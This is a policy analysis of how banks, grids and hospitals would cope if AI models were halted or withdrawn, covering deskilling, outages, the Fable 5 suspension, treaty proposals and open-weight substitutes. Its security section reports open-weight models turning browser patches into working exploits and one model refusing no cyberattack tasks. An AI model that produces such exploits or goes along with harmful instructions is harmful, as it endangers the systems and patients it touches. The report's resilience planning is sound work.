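Even a temporary dip would matter to an operator, because it would come in the first days after a withdrawal, when the backlog is growing and staff are still reorganising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, recommends regular "AI-off practice" and separate records of performance with and without AI. Both seem worthwhile, and the records would show whether the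 practice was frequent enough. No study yet shows how often staff need to practise.

People who have never done the work without AI may be a bigger problem than experienced staff who are out of practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several relevant experiments. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice than students who never had it, but worse in a later test without AI. A tutoring version that guided students largely avoided this harm. Programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI knew it less well afterwards. *Brainrot* reports that this experiment had 52 participants, and that those with AI were also weaker at reading and debugging code. In another experiment, however, AI helped at the time and caused no later decline.

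How people use the AI may therefore matter more than whether they have it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reaches this conclusion, but cautions that limiting ready-made answers may preserve learning but has not yet made people better than those who never used AI. An insurer could apply the idea by having trainees decide some requests before they see the AI's answer. Because this is slower, the insurer might do it for only one request in ten.

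Software maintenance has a related problem. Kalache, who used to keep LinkedIn's systems running, argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026) that engineers learn how their systems fail by fixing routine faults. If AI fixes those, engineers will have had less practice when a fault comes up that it can't fix. Kalache has no data on how much slower engineers become. A bank could collect such data by having engineers fix one routine fault a week without AI and tracking how long the repairs take.

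### Whether the people are still there

Few public sources show whether companies that adopted AI still have enough people to replace it. Two well-known cases come from customer service. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The next month it reversed the decision and apologised. The staff's union said calls had been increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again because the quality of service had suffered.

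Both companies misjudged how much they still needed people, even though their AI was working. They had months to correct the mistake. If the AI service were withdrawn, they might have only days, and former staff may have found other jobs by then. But two cases can't show how common such cuts are, and companies that cut staff without trouble attract less attention.

An operator can also lose its fallback without laying anyone off, if it stops replacing people who retire. Total headcount won't show this, so an assessor should ask how many employees could do the task by hand today and how many could in the year before the AI arrived. If the number has fallen from 160 to 100, the assessor should ask where the other 60 went. People who moved to another department may be able to return the same day, although they would probably need some retraining.

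### Why Ukrainian crews could restore power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how they opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, then disabled the devices that control rooms used to operate the breakers remotely. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand and restored power within six hours.

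No AI was involved, but this is one of the best-documented cases of people taking over an essential service from automation. It was possible partly because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, according to E&E News. The companies also still had crews who, as a US official put it, "got in trucks and knew where to go". The crews could manage without the wiped computers because a worker standing at a substation can see whether a breaker is open.

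The task also suited people unusually well. The attack left a fixed number of breakers to close, and once a crew had closed one, it generally stayed closed. In terms of the backlog formula, the crews started with a backlog but almost no new work arrived, whereas an insurer that loses its AI gets another 12,000 requests every morning.

But the recovery was incomplete, and more than two months later the companies were still running the substations by hand. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with company staff, describes their operations at that stage as constrained. The attack was also fairly small. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) praises the response but rates the effect on the power system as low, because the outage reached a very small share of Ukraine's customers. With ten times as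 many substations to visit, the companies might have run out of crews.

Utilities elsewhere may find it harder to operate manually. A US official told E&E News that keeping some manual control is easier with staff in one small region than across several states. In the same article, Tom Fanning, then head of the US utility Southern Company, suggested running the power industry manually as a fallback because "We used to do it." But many of the people who did it may have retired since.

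SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing the response, and CISA advises operators to practice their contingency plans. A utility could rehearse the hardest part without cutting anyone's power. It could give its crews a list of 50 substations without warning and time how long it takes to get someone to each one who has the right keys and knows which breaker to close.

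## What outages and forced model changes show

Operators rarely switch off their AI on purpose, but they sometimes lose access because of their suppliers. One advantage of an unplanned outage over a drill is that managers can't schedule it for a quiet week or put their best people on duty. If an outage starts for reasons unrelated to the users' work, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare what people did with and without the service.

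Outages are less useful for judging a long halt, because most last only hours and people usually have something else to turn to.

| Interruption | What stopped | How long | What users still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outages, from 2023 | One chatbot | Usually hours | Other chatbots and their normal sources |
| Italy's block, 2023 | ChatGPT in one country | 4 weeks | Ways round the block, and other AI tools |
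| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | One new frontier model, worldwide | 19 days | The same developer's older models |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Windows computers at many organisations | About 5 hours for a typical hospital disruption | Paper, and systems the fault missed |
| Amazon cloud outage, 2025 | Many services in one US region | About 15 hours | Systems that ran elsewhere |

### AI outages that last a few hours

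AI services fail often. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and cloud providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 were disruptions of an hour to a day in the services that developers of large AI models sell to other software makers. These disruptions lasted 3.6 hours on average. Anthropic had 303 and OpenAI had 175. A single disruption may affect only some customers or features.

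A hospital or bank whose software uses a hosted model has probably been through several outages already. It could check whether work slowed down during them by comparing the outage times with its own records, which would cost much less than running a drill.

The best-known research on such outages is the stock market study that the FSB cited. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces, volume fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. Individual trades also moved prices less, which suggests that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

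This evidence is early and comes from few events. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) counts only 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. But other studies support the same conclusion. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which small investors' trades began to match an AI model's reading of the news soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped matching it during outages. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that share prices took longer to absorb information while ChatGPT was down. A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, described in LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market* (2026), extends the method to outages of Claude and Gemini, which should help separate the effect of losing AI from anything specific to ChatGPT.

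These studies show that investors use AI enough to affect the market, but not that the market depends on it. Trading continued during the outages, and investors who wanted a chatbot's opinion could usually wait until later that day. Outages also may not occur entirely at random. In Wu's registry, excess demand caused 19% of the disruptions with a stated cause. If investors use ChatGPT most on the busiest trading days, outages will tend to fall on those days, and a simple comparison of trading with and without outages will understate how much trading the outages prevent.

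Wu's own study is more useful for measuring dependence because it separates writing software from running it. It covers automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records the trading programs people release and the trades those programs make. Wu compared days when Anthropic or OpenAI had outages with other days.

On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level (uncertainty range 49% to 92%). It was also low two days later, and seemed to rebound on the third day. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, which is only just distinguishable from zero change. Programs already in use kept running, and the most common kind of trade, which profits from price differences between markets, ran at 99% of its normal rate during outages.

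This fits the expectation that a bank would keep running if it lost its coding agents, but would make repairs and upgrades more slowly. The one exception was liquidations, in which a program repays part of a risky loan in exchange for the borrower's collateral. They fell to between a quarter and a half of their usual level in the main comparisons. Liquidations depend on sudden price movements, and Wu does not settle what caused the drop. Cryptocurrency traders may also behave differently from a bank's engineers, who have to test changes more thoroughly and can't always put off a repair.

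Some workers may keep part of the benefit of AI after they lose access to it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned better ways of working from it. The Polish doctors, by contrast, may have lost skills.

People may also behave differently in a short outage than in a long halt. If they expect a service back by evening, it often makes sense to wait, so the fall in new trading programs may show how many people chose to wait, not how many couldn't work. In a halt with no end date, more of them would look for a substitute, but work would keep piling up for those who couldn't find one.

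### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. ChatGPT was therefore unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). The interruption lasted much longer than an ordinary outage, and at first nobody knew when it would end.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italians with other Europeans before and after the block, using data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured output by whether a user published a release, a finished version of some software. Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Among users who belonged to an organisation, total activity on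 the site showed no systematic change, so people seem to have kept working but finished less.

Programmers may have recovered partly by evading the block. Google searches for tools that bypass censorship rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people quickly found ways around the restriction. But their data on programmers are separate from their data on these tools, so they can't show that the programmers who recovered were the ones who evaded the block.

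The 50% figure also needs caution because the researchers' later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers about 36,000 users, has more mixed results. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work in the short term without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes the overall effect as not significant and notes that the study covers only a short period after the block began. The study therefore provides little evidence about the later weeks of the four-week block.

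A hospital couldn't get around a block the way the Italian programmers did. Its staff can't send patients' records through Tor to a service that the government has blocked, and its vendor chooses which model its software connects to. Evasion would also fail after a worldwide withdrawal, because the model would no longer be running anywhere.

A block like Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT may cause more disruption today than it did then, at least for organisations that have built AI into their systems. In early 2023, a programmer typically copied questions into ChatGPT and pasted the answers back. Software that calls a model automatically, thousands of times a day, was much less common than it is now.

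### When ordinary software fails

Failures of ordinary software suggest what happens when many essential services lose the same supplier at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent surgery, as Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports.

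Researchers at the University of California San Diego later measured the effect on US hospitals by scanning their internet-connected systems before, during and after the failure and recording which ones stopped responding (Becker's Hospital Review, *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*). At least 759 hospitals, or 34% of those studied, had a disruption. The median disruption lasted about five hours, but some lasted more than 48 (Gamble, 2025, *UCSD Study*).

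The team found 1,098 disrupted services. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that 239 of them (22%) were patient-facing, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research. The other 632, more than half, had some other purpose or an unclear one. Scanning doesn't rely on hospitals to report their own failures, but it can't detect a crashed ward computer that has no link to the public internet, and it doesn't measure what happened to patients.

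On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that keeps track of server addresses disrupted Amazon's cloud services in Virginia, and with them thousands of apps and websites. The outage hit many financial firms at once.

Losing an AI model would probably have a smaller immediate effect than a hospital computer crash or a cloud outage at a bank. A hospital whose computers crash may lose access to patient records, test results and scans all at once. If it lost only an AI model, staff would still have the records and could do much of the work themselves. The same applies to a bank that loses access to its accounts, payment software and website when a cloud region fails.

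Evidence from these crashes may also understate the effect of a long halt. The crashes were obvious, and the suppliers restored service as fast as they could. But staff may not notice that a single AI tool has stopped, and a developer under a government order can't bring it back.

An outage's length matters most when work piles up. The health insurer in the earlier example falls behind by 4,500 requests a day without its AI. A five-hour outage would add fewer than 1,000 requests to its backlog, while a 19-day outage would add 85,500, nearly five times the backlog it can tolerate. An insurer that coped well with a dozen short outages could still fail badly in a long one.

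A cloud failure can take down AI models and other services at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which loss did the damage. Failures at cloud companies and similar suppliers were the most common stated cause of the AI disruptions in Wu's registry, at 27%, although most status reports give no cause. Wu checked whether simultaneous cloud failures could explain the fall in new trading programs, and the result hardly changed. Other studies of AI outages should make the same check.

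A cluster of technology failures in November 2026 is not evidence of what happens when infrastructure loses AI. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 was disrupted for almost 24 hours and that US airlines cancelled 12,462 flights on 13 November, when a separate fault hit air traffic systems. Officials had no evidence of a connection. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine incidents that week and notes that, according to press reports, none involved a cyberattack. Only one was at an AI developer, Anthropic. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about outages, received 6.4 million US reports in a week, but its research chief said the cluster was partly coincidence (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). Some officials blamed hurried software patches, but a faulty patch is a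 very different problem from the loss of an AI model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The closest thing yet to a service withdrawal began on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a frontier model released three days earlier. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version for selected cyber security users that had fewer safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, notes that the order restricted a running service, whereas earlier controls had covered things such as encryption software.

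The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives several details useful for planning for a withdrawal.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order. A hospital that can tolerate only a four-hour outage couldn't have waited that long. If governments want to exempt critical infrastructure from a withdrawal, developers will need a list of the exempt customers, and a way to recognise their traffic, before the order arrives.

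Anthropic also restored the model in stages, starting with its own services, and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. It had added a stricter safety filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to an older model. Operators should retest a model after a suspension because it may behave differently.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measures what programmers lost in the suspension. The study followed 297 GitHub users who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The main measure was the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within seven days.

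The first group switched models very quickly. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of its proposed changes while the model was available and in under 1% during the suspension, when 75% named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to +4.3. The group didn't slow down during the suspension either. Its members proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

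But this was an easy test, because three days is too short to come to depend heavily on a model, and many of these people had probably used Opus 4.8 the week before. The acceptance rate was already about 93% before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise it. Authors approved nearly all of their own changes, so the acceptance rate measures whether they considered the work finished, not whether it was good. Hua could identify the model in only about 1% of accepted changes that people made with Anthropic's coding tool, although these seemed similar to the rest.

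The suspension was a service withdrawal, but Hua's results are better evidence about a release halt, because Fable 5's users went back to an existing model. Hua also studied five upgrades that developers chose to make in 2026. The newer models scored between 5 and 18 points higher on a coding test, but the acceptance rate didn't rise detectably after any of the upgrades. Missing one upgrade therefore seems to do little immediate harm to programmers' output, at least by this measure, though missing several years of them could do much more.

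Withdrawing every frontier model would be a much harder test. In Hua's study, people moved three-quarters of the work to another capable model from the same company, and they could select it in the same software. If the government had withdrawn that model too, they would have had to find an open-weight model or write more of the code themselves. The study doesn't show how long that would have taken.

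### How long a planned switch takes

AI companies regularly retire older models, which forces customers to switch even when nothing has gone wrong. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly available model. OpenAI gave developers three months to stop using GPT-4.5, which it had offered as a preview.

These periods show how much time a developer is willing to give, not how much customers need. One customer may finish switching models in a week, while another may do nothing for 50 days and then rush. Retirements also tend to be easier than a withdrawal, because the developer usually offers a replacement that works with the same software, and customers can run both models side by side until they are satisfied.

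A newer model isn't always an acceptable substitute. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. Most of them probably missed the old model's style, which wouldn't matter much to a hospital. But a hospital could have a similar problem if the new model formatted its answers in a way that another program couldn't read.

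An operator can use each model retirement to improve its estimate of how long it would take to restore a function with a substitute. It should record how long each stage takes, leaving out the time when nobody was working on it. The example below is invented.

| Stage of the switch | Planned retirement | Sudden withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before work starts | 30 days | None |
| Connecting the new model | 1 day | 1 day, or longer with a new supplier |
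| Testing it on old cases | 14 days | 14 days, unless the operator tested it earlier |
| Approval and staff training | 7 days | 7 days |
| Total | 52 days | 22 days or more |

Neither 52 days nor one day is a good estimate of how long this operator needs to switch models. Connecting the new model is the quickest part. Fable 5's users could switch within a day partly because they could judge the new model's work as they used it, which let them skip most of the other steps. A hospital that uses AI to check medicines has to test a new model before relying on it. It could save most of the 22 days by testing a substitute in advance and repeating the test whenever its current model or the substitute changes.

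The US government's dispute with Anthropic could have provided better evidence, because it pressured many civilian agencies to replace Claude at about the same time. In August 2026, a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempts to punish and ban the company were unlawful (Alder, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). An appeals court upheld a related Pentagon measure the following month. By late October, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, had expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Agencies can get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

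No agency appears to have published how long it took to replace Claude or what that cost. The new agreement isn't evidence that agencies couldn't manage without Claude, since a large discount is reason enough to buy. Agencies that did switch should have records such as when they lost access, when staff could use a replacement, how many hours they spent on testing, and what work they dropped in between. The Government Accountability Office could collect these records from a few agencies and publish the results. It should report chat assistants separately from models built into other software, because staff can start using a different chatbot the same day, while the built-in models may have taken months to replace.

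## Judging which halts would disrupt which services

Federal agencies haven't published how long they took to replace Claude, and few banks, grid operators or hospitals publish how they would manage without AI. Any judgement about what a halt would disrupt therefore relies on a few measurements and a lot of inference.

The table below applies the dependence test to eight integrations. M means someone has measured or documented the entry, I means it is an inference from how such systems usually work, and U means no public evidence settles it. Training halts and release halts share a column because existing models keep running under both.

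| Integration | Model and supplier | Tolerable outage | Fallback | Training or release halt | Service withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks: scoring card payments for fraud | Predictive; bank or vendor (I) | Minutes (I) | Older rules, if the bank kept them (U) | Keeps running (I) | Keeps running (I) |
| Banks: maintaining software | Frontier; hosted by its developer or a cloud (I) | Hours for an urgent fault (I) | Engineers, at an unknown speed (U) | Keeps running (I) | Stops; urgent repairs may take too long (U) |
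| Grids: forecasting demand | Predictive; operator or vendor (I) | A few hours before a storm (I) | Older model of unknown accuracy (U) | Keeps running (I) | Keeps running (I) |
| Grids: reviewing requests to take equipment out of service (California's Genie pilot) | Generative; OATI's data centres (M) | Days (I) | Planning staff, who already did this work (M) | Keeps running (I) | Little effect (I) |
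| Hospitals: scoring sepsis risk | Predictive; hospital or record supplier (I) | Short, but no agreed figure (U) | Nurses with a bedside score (I) | Keeps running (I) | Keeps running (I) |
| Hospitals: taking notes | Generative; vendor's cloud, often with a frontier model (I) | About a day in clinics (I) | Typing or dictation, about 16 extra minutes per 8 hours with patients (M) | Keeps running (I) | Stops at many hospitals, but passes the test (I) |
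| Hospitals: summarising records when nurses change shifts | Generative; probably hosted (I) | Minutes (I) | Briefing in person, if shifts overlap for long enough (U) | Keeps running (I) | Stops; result unclear (U) |
| All sectors: finding and fixing security flaws | Frontier; hosted (I) | Depends on attackers (U) | Security staff, older scanners or open-weight models (U) | Keeps running, but may lose its lead over attackers (I) | Stops; may fail the test (U) |

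Only three of the 40 entries rest on measurements or documents. Another 27 are inferences, which may be wrong for a particular operator. The operator's fraud vendor, for example, may have added a frontier model to its product last month.

Neither a training halt nor a release halt would stop anything in the table. Fraud scoring, demand forecasting and sepsis scoring would also keep running under a service withdrawal because they use predictive models.

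The note-taker and the outage-request tool would probably pass the test because staff can do the work in time. That leaves software maintenance, shift summaries and security. A hospital could test shift summaries in a week by turning them off on one ward and timing the handovers. A bank could time its engineers' repairs in the same way. Security is much harder to test, because the result depends partly on what attackers do.

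### When models keep running but stop improving

A training halt or a release halt would still affect operators eventually, because the world would change while the models stayed the same.

Operators would still need to retrain predictive models, such as a grid's demand model, and a halt would probably allow this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval. Suppose a demand model has a million parameters and goes through 20 years of hourly data 100 times. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each data point, training it would take about 10¹⁴ operations, or one hundred-millionth of the approval threshold.

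Language models have little information about events after their training data ends. A hospital's billing tool would lack next year's codes, and a coding agent would lack information about the latest version of a software library. Operators can often solve this without training the model further by including the new codes or manual in what they send to it.

Faults may be harder to fix. Suppose, six months into a halt, a hospital finds that its model leaves allergies out of discharge letters when the patient's record is very long. The developer could warn customers or add an automatic check, but the best repair might be more training. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would cap post-training of existing models, so it might allow a small repair but forbid a large one. Governments could allow repairs that don't make a model more capable, but someone would have to inspect each one.

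Developers also retire old models when they have better ones to sell. If a developer retired a model during a release halt, its customers might lose the service with no newer model to replace it. A government could prevent this by requiring developers to keep existing models available, and operators can ask for the same in their contracts.

Plans that assume AI will improve are easy to miss because a halt to AI development wouldn't disrupt them on the first day. Suppose a bank has 100 engineers who maintain its older systems, and 40 will retire by 2029. The bank doesn't plan to replace them because it expects AI to do their work by then. If its current AI can do the work of only 15, a halt would leave the bank 25 engineers short. An assessor can find such cases by asking whether each critical function would still have enough staff in three years if its AI never improved. The bank would have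 time to recruit, so the shortage would mainly be a cost, but it could give managers a reason to oppose a halt.

### What current proposals would stop

Most of the prominent proposals would leave existing services running. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent superintelligence while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to cover the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025 that took about four times the maximum. Developers could still make better small models as their methods improved, though the treaty would restrict some research into those methods.

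The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The parameters of a leading open-weight model take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a hospital within the limit would have just enough memory to run one copy on site. A bank with a larger cluster would have to accept inspectors or move its work to a monitored data centre.

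An earlier draft, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement about whether limits on computation should cover only a model's initial training or also its post-training and use. Depending on the wording, a limit that included use could restrict a model that hospitals and banks already rely on.

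Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes something much narrower in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and suggests a law with five elements. One is a waiting period, 60 to 90 days according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. This would not disrupt services at a hospital or bank, because the rule covers only AI research.

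Other parts of the plan could affect operators more. According to *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Capability thresholds would also block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety. These measures amount to a training halt or a release halt for particular models. If the law defined "deployment" to include models that customers already use, these measures could also lead to a service withdrawal.

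Anthropic has already taken some steps by itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, although safety and security work can go ahead. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The postponement and the pause are small, real examples of a training halt and a release halt. Neither takes away a model that an operator already uses. They are a mild test because customers can still buy newer models from other companies.

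A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill's effect on current services would depend on how the government defined superintelligence and what the department chose to police.

None of these plans is meant to withdraw the models that infrastructure uses now. An urgent order suspended Fable 5, and operators should probably expect any future withdrawal to be a similar emergency measure that they can't study in advance.

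### Open-weight models as substitutes

After a service withdrawal, many operators would look for an open-weight model. The best ones are now close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was about 93 days behind, counting from when a hosted model first reached 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

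These lags change constantly. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November, and the gap grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Operators should therefore try a substitute on their own cases before trusting its score.

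Even so, a lag of several months should make little difference to most infrastructure tasks. If a hospital was satisfied with the discharge letters that the best hosted model wrote on 1 September, it would probably be satisfied with Kimi's in December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight and hosted models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Drafting a letter or correcting a payment takes minutes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, which describes much of what banks and hospitals use AI for.

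Essential services probably need only a small part of existing computing capacity. As an example with invented numbers, suppose doctors in a large country use AI for three million notes in an eight-hour day, each note takes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a set of 16 chips can process 5,000 tokens a second. The notes would then need about 210 sets, or roughly 3,300 chips. Training a single frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more.

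Everyone else would be switching too, so a hospital could end up in a queue behind companies that use AI for advertising or to write games, unless it had reserved capacity or the host put essential services first. More capacity could become available quickly, because a withdrawal would leave idle the chips that had run frontier models. Cloud companies could load open-weight models onto them, unless the government wanted the chips switched off.

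Location may be a problem for operators outside the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. A European bank that rented a substitute might therefore depend on an American data centre, and an American order could also apply to that data centre.

An operator that switches models still has to connect the new one, test it and train staff, which took 22 days in the earlier example of a sudden withdrawal. Some would also have to add safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks in one evaluation. This hardly matters for a tool that drafts discharge letters, but it matters more for an agent that can change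 a bank's systems, because the model would be unlikely to refuse harmful instructions from someone who gained control of the agent. An operator whose rules exclude Chinese models would have to use Ergo or another alternative, and should test it in advance.

A halt on frontier models might also cover the open-weight models that could replace them. If a government withdrew frontier models because of their capabilities, an open-weight model that matched the frontier of three months ago would raise nearly the same concern. The case for including a substitute in the halt therefore gets stronger as the substitute gets better.

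A government could order cloud companies to stop hosting open-weight models, but copies on operators' own computers would be much harder to reach. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

An assessor should estimate two restoration times, one for an open-weight model in a rented cloud and one for a copy on the operator's own computers, because only the operator's own copy is likely to remain available in a broad withdrawal. To keep such a copy ready, a hospital needs the chips, a tested connection to its records and someone who knows how to start the model, but it doesn't need to run it every day.

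### Software defence

Security is the hardest case, because how long an operator can manage without AI depends on how fast attackers work. When a software company releases an update, or patch, to fix a flaw, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it.

In this invented example, attackers need three days to turn a fix into a working attack. A hospital that uses AI to test patches installs them in two days, before the attack is ready. Without AI, it takes 14 days, so each flaw leaves the hospital exposed for 11 days. With 20 serious flaws a month, about seven would be open to attack on an average day.

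A service withdrawal could put the hospital in this position because attackers could keep the models they had downloaded. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, on fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Visiting a website was enough to let the attacker take files from the user's computer.

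Defenders with access to hosted frontier models currently have a lead, which they would lose at once if those models were withdrawn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier hosted models for Epoch AI in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

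In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes their view that it is no longer possible to restrict these abilities to people with good intentions. Defenders clearly benefit a lot from AI too. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems in 2026, and Parekh reports that its models did much of the finding. That total doesn't show how many were serious.

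Some evidence also suggests that attackers have done less damage than people feared. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little sign that much had changed. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", then overstretched emergency security teams. Lambert still largely expects the industry to cope, but is nervous about the prediction. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox example, the attacker would also have to get the right people to visit the website.

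A few quiet weeks are weak evidence, though, since some attackers enter a network and wait months before doing anything visible. Lambert's observation is evidence against an immediate collapse of infrastructure, but not against a gradual rise in successful attacks.

Defenders could also use open-weight models after a withdrawal. A hospital's security team could run the same GLM model as the attackers and would have the advantage of knowing its own network. Attackers would also lose access to hosted frontier models, but they would probably lose less than defenders, because the filters on those models block many attacks, while developers give selected security teams less restricted versions.

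How much a halt would disrupt a service depends heavily on which part of the work AI does. If AI finds software flaws faster than people can patch them, an operator may already have hundreds waiting for repair. Losing the tool that finds flaws would then change little for weeks, but losing a tool that tests patches would slow repairs immediately.

For this reason, a withdrawal would probably harm defence more at software companies, which find flaws and write the fixes, than at hospitals and utilities, which mostly install them. Hospitals and utilities would still suffer if the fixes came later. A hospital that uses no AI in its own security could therefore depend on AI at the company that makes its operating system, and its inventory would not show this.

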